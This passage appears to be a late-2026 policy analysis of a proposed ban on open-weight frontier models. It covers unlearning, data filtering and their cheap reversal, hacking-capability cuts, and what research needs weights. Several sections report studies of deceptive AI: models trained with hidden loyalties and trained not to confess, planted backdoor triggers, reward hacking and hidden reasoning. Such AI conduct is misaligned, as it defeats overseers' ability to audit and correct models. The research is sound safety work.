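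Developers have also tried to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects from finished models, a technique known as unlearning. Casper and colleagues find that the effects rarely last. The inventors of unlearning methods often report that the effects survive thousands of rounds of retraining meant to undo them, but when other researchers test the same models, the best methods withstand only a few hundred. Even thousands of rounds might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

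Size gives some protection. Tse and colleagues argue that running and retraining the largest open models takes so much hardware and expertise that mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse them this way. That is a fair point about Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it applies less to models that somebody else has already altered and put on a rented server.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter a model's training data, for example by removing virology papers, so that the model can't easily provide information it never learned. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, since a form that OpenAI tried for gpt-oss proved ineffective.

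Filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but attackers can still undo it at low cost. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, attackers needed up to 10,000 rounds of retraining to restore what filtering had removed from a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single attack of this kind would cost about $50 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning.

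Maiwald and colleagues then ran the most thorough recent test in biology. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out the viral proteins worked as intended, and it worked better in bigger models. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Filtered models improved with size only about 36% as much on viruses, but 99% as much on other proteins.

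The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing viral data. This restored nearly all the lost ability, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. The 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much computing as the 650-million-parameter one, roughly in proportion to its size. If the same were true of language models, undoing the filtering in a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about 400 times as much as in O'Brien's experiment, or $20,000. That is a long extrapolation from small models, and the true figure could be lower because Kimi K3 uses only part of its network at a time. A cost of $20,000 would keep out some lone amateurs, but not an organisation with a budget.

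Attackers may not always have to restore the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove, because some of it may remain in the model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests in which researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in filtered biology models and that common techniques could recover it. Attackers also need less skill than before. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that retraining a biological model used to take experience in computational biology, some of which AI coding assistants now supply. GovAI regards filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers.

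In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) published a more promising method in the paper *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of a model's training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents in one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. The results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters, were as follows (a token is a word or part of a word).

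| Safeguard | Text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 × |
| The same, plus unlearning afterwards | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 × |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 × |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 × |

The advantage grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to twenty times in the largest. General ability hardly fell, though ability in biology, the neighbouring subject, fell somewhat more. But an attacker could still undo the safeguard with only two million tokens of text, about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion the model was trained on. The result is encouraging, but so far it applies only to small models. If the advantage kept growing in models a thousand times larger, suppression could become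 a serious obstacle.

None of these methods stops a model from using information in documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. A model connected to the internet can look for such documents itself. It may search badly without knowledge of the subject, as a person would, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

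### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it is close to ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best example, since Moonshot measured it with and without the filter. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

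Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

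The risk this release adds depends a great deal on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a big step up for attackers from Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%, but DeepSeek already had a rival open model, V4.1-Flash, that scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell just short of that score and would have beaten it without the filter. Moonshot said it aimed to keep its open weights from pushing hacking ability past what already existed, and it says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard the filter succeeded. If every developer adopted the same standard, open models would still keep getting more dangerous, since each could match the best closed models of a few months earlier.

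### Defenders, attackers and missing records

The evidence that open models help defenders is mostly good arguments and a few cases. The clearest case is still Hugging Face, which used open models to analyse a break-in after closed ones had refused. Moonshot argues that open models let people check old software that rarely gets a security review. AISI's costs support this. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid 28 cents a task for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, so a hospital with a small budget could check about 45 times as much code with the open model. Tse and colleagues list faster response to attacks among the benefits of openness but don't measure it.

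Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard them all, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward thinking AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as useful to defence, because defenders with the best closed models get a few months to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But organisations without access to those models may first get such abilities from an open model.

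Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Open weights probably add a lot of risk here, since a company hosting such a model could block the requests and report the user. But a ban on new frontier releases would do almost nothing about these generators, because they are already in circulation and most would fall well below any threshold for a frontier model.

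The break-ins at South Korean banks are closer to what supporters of a ban fear, because the attacker's tool reportedly ran on a DeepSeek model. Public reports don't show whether the attacker could have done the same with an older open model or a jailbroken closed one, so it is unclear how much the DeepSeek model added to the attacker's abilities.

Incident counts are also likely to understate the danger of open models relative to closed ones. Bengio and colleagues base their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks on analyses by AI companies. These companies can review their own customers' activity, but nobody has such records for downloaded models.

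### What a dated ban would prevent

A ban would prevent very little at first, and its effect would build up over time. If the doubling time of 5.7 months continued, then after a year without a ban the best open model could handle hacking tasks about

2^(12 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 4.3

times as long as at the start. After two years the figure would be about 18. A ban that worked perfectly would deny attackers that growth. In practice they would get part of it anyway by training exempt models further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

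A ban would moderately help defend against hacking by lengthening the lag before open models catch up with closed ones. Most damage from a cyberattack can be repaired, and a lag of a few months is long enough to fix many flaws if defenders use closed models to find them first. A longer lag would help organisations that are slow to update their software. But the ban would also deprive some defenders of new open models when they have nothing else as good, and the measurements don't show which effect is larger.

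In biology, a lag of four to seven months helps defenders much less. Nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus that quickly, and Amodei thinks the defence could take years. Defenders also need open weights less, because the laboratories that make vaccines are few enough for a company to vet. If an open model became able to give a malicious group decisive help, the harm could be enormous even if a closed model had reached the same capability half a year earlier. The group would still need a laboratory, materials and skilled people, so a model is only part of the danger. But stopping that one release could do far more good than stopping any single release of a better hacking tool.

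A narrower rule also has the best chance of working in biology. A developer can remove virology from a model without making it much worse at anything else, whereas Moonshot could remove only a little hacking skill without also removing programming skill. So far, undoing the removal costs too little for a government to rely on it, but that could change if suppression during training holds up in frontier models. A ban based on general capability doesn't fit the biological danger well, since it would allow a protein model with 3 billion parameters whose safeguards someone could undo for $80.

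## Which kinds of research need the weights

In its first few years, a ban on new open-weight frontier models would do little harm to most published research, because most researchers who download models choose small or old ones, which the ban would not cover. It would do serious harm to the work of a smaller group, many of them AI safety researchers, who need to look inside the strongest models, train them further or keep a copy.

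### What each kind of work requires

Researchers can have four kinds of access to a model. With chat access, they send it text and read its answers. In remote experiments, they send code to the developer's computers, which run it on the hidden weights and return the results. With the weights, they have their own copy of the model. With the training code and data, they can see how the developer made the model, even if they don't have the model.

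Chat access is enough for some serious science. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, worked out which scientific claims closed and open-weight models can support. One closed model that does a task is enough to prove that some language model can do it. A closed model can also suggest answers that people then check.

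Claims about how a closed model will behave in future are harder to support because the company may change the model. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A commercial chatbot also comes with hidden instructions and filters, so outsiders can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. They also see only text, but a doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis needs the probabilities it gave to the alternatives.

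Open weights solve these problems for anyone who wants to test or compare models. Michaelov and colleagues find closed models unsuitable for research into a model's inner workings, and open weights only sometimes sufficient, because the researcher may also need the training data or code. By "closed" they mean models available only through chat, so their finding doesn't rule out remote experiments.

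Interpretability researchers use a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, to try to explain what it does. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small open-weight Google model to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. They then tested whether tools that read a model's internals helped an AI agent predict that model's decisions. They needed the weights to train the models and to run the tools.

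Training a finished model further is called fine-tuning. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. A company could sell fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights, but to support this kind of research it would have to let strangers train its model to deceive people.

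Safety evaluators can learn a lot from chat access, as UK AISI did about the hacking skills of closed models. But a model may have dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators miss fewer of these abilities if they can also see the model's activations and fine-tune it.

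Some research does not require anyone else's weights. Training science, for example, studies how data and methods shape a model. Maiwald and colleagues answered one question in this field by training protein models with and without viral proteins, which required data, code and computing power.

Compression fits a model onto cheaper machines, usually by storing each weight less precisely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2020 and 2025 this technique became five times as common among models downloaded from Hugging Face. Domain adaptation means fine-tuning a general model for a field such as chemistry. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that when scientists adopted an open model, they customised it 40% of the time, compared with 18% for closed models. Closed models therefore allow some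 adaptation, but much less than open ones.

Finally, anyone who wants to repeat a published experiment needs the same version of the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Among the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one that the company had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so the number of affected papers is probably higher.

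| Kind of work | Least access that is enough | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model does | Chat | UK AISI's hacking tests |
| Testing what it could do after tampering | Remote fine-tuning, or weights | O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on data filtering |
| Interpretability | Remote experiments on activations, or weights | Zhong and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning to build test models | Remote fine-tuning with few restrictions, or weights | Sheshadri and colleagues |
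| Training science | Code, data and computing power | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Compression for use elsewhere | Weights | Longpre and colleagues |
| Domain adaptation | A fine-tuning service, or weights if the data is confidential | Trišović and colleagues |
| Repeating an experiment | A company that keeps old versions, or weights | Dong and colleagues |

Only compression research strictly requires the weights. Most other research could in principle use remote access instead, if developers offered enough of it.

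### How much researchers use open models

Open models are about as common as closed ones in research on language technology. Dong and colleagues found that 54% of the papers published since 2023 used an open-weight language model, and 48% used a closed model from one of the three big American companies. Many researchers used both.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles from all the sciences and found 157,446 that used a language model as a tool or studied one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used a single model family used an open one. Among papers that used several families, usually to compare them, 87% included an open one.

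Trišović and colleagues give a higher figure, with open models making up 78% of those adopted. They counted AI models of every kind up to 2024, and vision models, many of them small and old, accounted for most of the use. A ban on new frontier models would not affect those.

Even among language models, researchers rarely use the largest. In Dong and colleagues' papers, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters, about 1/350 the size of Kimi K3. Dunivin found Moonshot's Kimi models in only 19 of 16,125 papers from 2026 that used a single model family, and in 1,382 of the 29,000 that used several. Kimi K3 came out too late to be included. This is the best evidence that a ban would at first have little effect on most researchers. It might understate their interest in large models, since many can't afford the hardware.

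Chinese companies make most of the open models that people use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. The first three figures below come from its data, and the last comes from Dunivin.

| Measure | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| New models that people made by adapting an open one, February 2026 | 70% |
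| Text that leading open models processed on the OpenRouter service, January 2026 | 73% |
| Open-model use in single-family papers, first half of 2026 | 60.5% |

Nearly all the adapted models in the Chinese share came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Download counts are a rough measure, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of people.

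In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Dunivin's figures suggest that the problem would be smaller outside China than the totals imply. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that in 2026, among papers that used a single model family, 37% of those with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model. Among those with no visible link to China, 9% did, and 18.5% used an open model from elsewhere. But losing Qwen would be a serious problem for researchers who compare models, since it appeared in 62% of the papers that used several families, almost as many as GPT.

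A release ban that covered only frontier models would let Alibaba keep publishing its small models. Research would continue to depend heavily on that one company's willingness to publish them.

### How quickly a frozen stock loses its value

Scientists who use AI as a tool are slow to adopt new models. Trišović and colleagues found that the average model was 3.3 years old when chemists published work using it, and 6 years old when physicists did. If new releases stopped at the end of 2026 and those habits continued, a typical physicist would not run out of newer open models until about 2032. The true date may be earlier, because the data ends in 2024 and includes many vision models. Slow adoption may also reduce how often scientists' work is cited. Papers that used a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, though differences in funding might explain that.

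Researchers who study language models switch models sooner. Llama appeared in 59% of Dunivin's multi-family papers in 2024 and 41% in 2026, while Mistral, the main European family, fell from 21% to 12%. Llama still kept most of its share over those two years. Under a ban, use of the frozen models would probably decline more slowly, since no better open model would replace them, but researchers might then be using them only because they had no alternative.

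An old model can also become more useful to interpretability researchers as others build tools for it. For Pando, published in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues used Gemma 2, which Google had released in July 2024. They chose it partly because it was quick to experiment on and partly because others had already built tools for reading its internals.

The exempt open models would become outdated soonest for safety researchers who want to study behaviour that weaker models can't produce. A researcher might want to know whether an AI agent hides its mistakes during a week of unsupervised work, and can't find out using a model that gets lost after a few hours. If the trend in hacking tasks continued, closed models two years after the cut-off date could handle tasks about 18 times as long as they could on that date. The best exempt models would improve only as much as further training allowed.

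### Which findings carry over to bigger models

If discoveries about small models also held for large ones, a ban would matter much less. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite two encouraging experiments with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it less toxic. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models and found a vector that suppressed the behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters. Once converted, the same vector cut the behaviour from about 100% to under 5% in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the other experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in a model with 8 billion parameters as that model's own vectors.

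These models were all small, and the largest was only eight times the size of the smallest in its experiment. A model with trillions of parameters is far larger than any of them.

Other results change with model size. Maiwald and colleagues' filtering and Glarou and Jaggi's suppression during training both worked better in bigger models, so anyone who tested only the smallest models would have badly underestimated the methods.

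Whether a tool for studying a model's internals works can depend as much on how the model was trained as on its size. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered activations helped an AI agent find hidden behaviours in some models that had learned them from written descriptions, raising its success rate from 40% to 47%. The tools made almost no difference with models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations, and they often hindered the agent when the researchers had trained the models harder to conceal what they were doing. All 56 models started from the same Llama model. A tool that works on the open models of 2026 might therefore fail on a closed model of 2028 that is the same size but trained differently.

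### Would an auditor rather have the weights or the training data?

The AI Futures Project holds that someone checking a model for a hidden agenda would learn more from its training code and data than from its weights. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* would take the weights if they had to choose today, because researchers have a reasonable number of tools that need only weights and far fewer that need only code and data.

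The commenter worried less about sabotage than about reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks by cheating. Developers presumably search their training data for this already, and their models still cheat. Even an auditor who found cheating in the data could not easily predict what the model would do on a new task. The commenter did see one good use for code. An auditor could look for places where training rewards something users don't want, and write tests for them. That might catch problems the other tools miss. The commenter concluded that nobody should be very confident about either answer.

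Another commenter thought weights would matter more as developers spent more of their computing on reinforcement learning. An auditor can read a fixed collection of text before training begins, but in reinforcement learning much of the material doesn't exist until training is under way, because the model generates it by attempting tasks. Records of those attempts show what the model did during training, but not how it will behave in unfamiliar situations or whether it has learned to hide its reasoning.

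Experiments in 2026 gave discouraging results for the tools that need weights. In AuditBench, an agent had ten guesses at each hidden behaviour and succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not look at activations, raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text, which the model continued outside the usual chat format. A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest lowered success to 22%.

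Pando found that asking models about their rules worked at least as well as any tool when the models had learned to explain those rules truthfully. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which measure how strongly each detail of the input affects the answer, improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several more elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit.

Similarly, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme found in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that none of the interpretability techniques they tried helped an agent predict how a model would respond to an altered prompt. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the value of three such tools depended on which bias the researchers had planted in a model for clinical tasks. All three helped an auditor find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. Part of the problem,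 according to *Weight Oracles* (2026), is that activations show only what a model does with a particular input, so an auditor has to know which inputs to try. The paper proposes using a language model to interpret the weights directly.

These results weaken the commenters' case for weights, but they don't show that code and data are better, because the agents in AuditBench and Pando had neither. An auditor with the training data could have identified each planted behaviour in AuditBench within minutes, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted it with thousands of conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. The AI Futures Project is therefore probably right about loyalties that a developer plants through data, as long as the auditor can read the data. Plan A, however, would hide most of the data from people. The commenters are probably right about reward hacking, which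 arises without anyone planting it.

Most of these experiments also needed open weights, regardless of which tool performed best, because the researchers had to build models with known secrets before they could test whether anyone could find them. A ban that started now would exempt the Llama and Gemma models they used.

### Experiments on hidden weights

Plan A's main substitute for open weights is to let anyone pay to run experiments inside the research data centres. A modest version of this already exists. *eDIF* (2025) describes NDIF, a service that lets researchers inspect or change a model's internal calculations by running their code on shared, already loaded models. The eDIF project is building a European equivalent. Such services help researchers who can't afford the hardware for a large model.

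Remote access could help scientists in poorer countries for the same reason. Dong and colleagues found that researchers in richer countries used open-weight models more, with a ten-percentage-point higher share of use corresponding to 20 to 33% higher income per person. Use of closed models had a much weaker link to wealth, which is consistent with people being able to use them without owning powerful computers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that free weights do less to equalise access between rich and poor countries than they might seem to.

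Outsiders now get very limited access to the internals of closed models, and only at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They think companies could safely offer much more access through a controlled interface. One danger they mention is that an outsider could work out a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. That wouldn't matter under Plan A, because the architecture would be public anyway.

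Plan A's security rules cause other problems for researchers. Activations would go into the database that no human may look at directly, yet activations are what interpretability researchers study. They could send in code to analyse them and receive a summary, but it is unclear how detailed the summary could be. The slow outgoing link would also get in the way. Suppose a model computes 8,000 activations for each token at each layer and stores each in two bytes. The activations of a single layer for a million tokens would fill 16 gigabytes, and sending them out at one megabyte a second would take

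16 × 10^9 ÷ 10^6 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

even if nobody else were using the link. Most analysis would have to happen inside, with researchers deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers with their own copy can follow up an odd result immediately.

Everything that enters or leaves would also go into a public database. Rivals could read a doctoral student's half-finished experiments. A hospital that wanted to adapt a model to its patients' records could not lawfully send them in.

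People with confidential data and people who want to compress a model and run it elsewhere would lose the most if remote experiments replaced open weights. Interpretability researchers could lose a little or a lot, depending on how much information about the models the operators release. All these groups would also need the data centres to keep old models available, which companies have not done well so far.

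### Small copies of closed models

In October 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian proposed a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish the weights of a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have the same or a very similar architecture, the same training data, and 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, and it would finish its training by learning from the big model's outputs. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the analog would have between 14 and 140 billion parameters, making it at least as large as the open models that most language researchers use now.

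Releasing the weights of smaller analogs would work well alongside a ban on frontier weights, since a law could easily set its threshold above the analogs. Researchers would get a steady supply of new models to examine, fine-tune, compress and keep. Before releasing an analog, a company would have to check that it didn't help people misuse the big model. It might well help them if both models had learned the same virology.

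Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That looks too low. They allow 5,700 hours on one chip for the main training. If the chip is an H100 running at full speed, that is about 2 × 10^22 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the budget would cover

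2 × 10^22 ÷ (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 420 billion tokens

Developers train frontier models on many trillions of tokens, and the proposal requires identical data. Ten trillion tokens would cost at least $1.6 million at the same prices. That is still only a few per cent of the assumed frontier budget, so the proposal remains workable at the corrected cost.

Its scientific basis is weaker. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original, while the steering experiments covered size gaps of at most eight times. An analog might also lack the behaviour that safety researchers are looking for. If a big model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, an analog trained only to imitate its answers might or might not pick up the habit. Failing to find a problem in the analog would therefore be weak evidence that the original doesn't have it.

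Safety researchers who study the most capable models would lose the most if analogs were the only replacement. Researchers who study training would gain less than it seems, because companies would have to publish their training scripts but only a general description of the data. Analogs might be better for everyone else than what they have now, since the leading closed developers rarely publish any weights.

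### Fully open models

The best models for training science are those whose developers publish everything. The best-known American example is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. If an OLMo model states a false fact, a researcher can search its training data for the source, then retrain a small version of the model without it. Nobody can do that with Kimi K3, because its full training data isn't public, though its weights are. Tse and colleagues, who favour open weights, acknowledge that weights alone aren't enough to reproduce a model's training.

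Such openness is becoming less common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's models between August 2025 and March 2026. People downloaded Qwen models 154 million times in February 2026 alone.

Full openness doesn't settle the auditing dispute either. One commenter on Plan A was surprised at how many people thought they could design a data audit that would warn them if OLMo was reward hacking on their task. OLMo would be a good model for testing such an audit, because an auditor could have its weights, code and data and compare what they learn from each.

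A ban on frontier weights wouldn't affect OLMo as long as its models stayed below the threshold, and a government could reduce the harm to research by funding more models like it. These could replace Qwen for much academic work, but they couldn't replace a frontier model for people who study dangerous capabilities, who would again lose the most. If Ai2 ever raised enough money to train a frontier model, the ban would let it publish the code and data but not the weights, so only groups that could afford to repeat the training could have a copy.

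## Who could rebuild a frontier model from published methods

Under Plan A, anyone who wanted a frontier model of their own would have to train it from the published methods. The computing for one training run costs roughly $140 million at late-2026 prices, which large companies and governments can pay but nearly all universities can't. Even those who could pay would lack much of the training data that helps make the model good, because the plan keeps it secret.

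### The price of one training run

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

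To turn this into money, suppose that a chip does 10^15 operations a second at full speed, which is about right for an Nvidia H100. In a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and at two dollars per chip-hour it costs $139 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth of that, or $14 million. To finish the larger run in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips.

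These assumptions are a little optimistic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) is one of the few documents in which the developer of a large model reports how many chip-hours training took. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours and also assumed a price of $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Its model has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 33% of 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, the 10^26 run would cost $170 million. Good figures on hardware utilisation are scarce, and Epoch AI has estimates for only 22 models.

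The price of chips could also change. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for AI computing appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Each extra dollar per chip-hour would add $69 million to the cost of the run. Buying 32,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost nearly $1 billion, far more than renting them, though the owner could reuse them.

The largest models also take more than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI estimates about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest figure for any model, though about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure, including many of the newest. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1,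 the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, took 4 × 10^24.

| Training run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 208 million | $417 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 653 million | $1.3 billion |

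### Costs beyond the final run

The final training run is usually the smaller part of a developer's spending on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before it: experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (text that other models write for training), tests of which ideas work, and whole models that the company never releases.

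Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for training and research. That $4.1 billion would have paid for about thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though much of that went to serving customers.

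The followers' own spending is a better guide to the cost of following the leaders. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts total spending at about $320 million for the Chinese developer MiniMax, including $140 million on research computing, and $310 million for Z.ai, including $180 million on research computing. A single training run of 10^26 FLOP would have used most or all of either company's research computing. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the following June, matched closed models from four months earlier on British hacking tests.

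Published methods would save a follower much of the cost of experiments, since it could skip the ideas that others had already tried and dropped. How much this is worth depends on how far progress relies on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

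By this formula, a company with as many researchers as Anthropic but a tenth of the computing power would improve its methods only about 35% as fast. Disclosure would let it use Anthropic's improvements without repeating the research, which helps laboratories more the less computing power they have. The formula is a rough modelling choice, but less computing power surely does slow improvement.

A follower with a complete recipe would still need practice runs, because a mistake in a run that takes three months is very expensive. If practice and failures cost as much as the final run, computing for the 10^26 model comes to about $280 million. A team of 150 at $350,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives as the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, would add $53 million a year. That makes about $330 million, close to the annual spending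 of MiniMax or Z.ai, before the company buys any data. (Both Chinese companies also ran commercial services and trained more than one model, so the match is partly luck.)

Data may be the hardest cost to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that OpenAI and Anthropic are each spending billions on it, including on reinforcement-learning environments, and that the data company Surge AI had more than a billion dollars in revenue. The usual FLOP figures also omit some of the computing that goes into data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the examples of distillation, synthetic data and the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. A follower that budgets only for the reported FLOP may therefore leave out a large expense.

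### How fast the price falls

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year as methods and data improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing required falls about sixfold a year. If so, a model as good as the $139 million one would cost $23 million after one year and $4 million after two, and university consortia could soon afford it.

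Ho and colleagues first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the training FLOP, k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b is how good the method and data are. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in computing is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

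The estimated saving varies widely across the three families. It is fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1, because if extra computing helps little, better methods must explain more of the progress. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the saving between a factor of 1 a year, at which the price never falls, and a factor of 50, at which the model costs $56,000 after two years.

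Other researchers' estimates vary about as widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year, based on a line drawn through the models that needed the least computing to reach each level of ability. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

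| Estimate | Yearly saving | $139 million model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with fixed data and size | 1.6 × | $87 million | $54 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 × | $23 million | $4 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 × | $14 million | $1.4 million |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16 to 60 × | $2.3 to 8.7 million | $39,000 to $540,000 |

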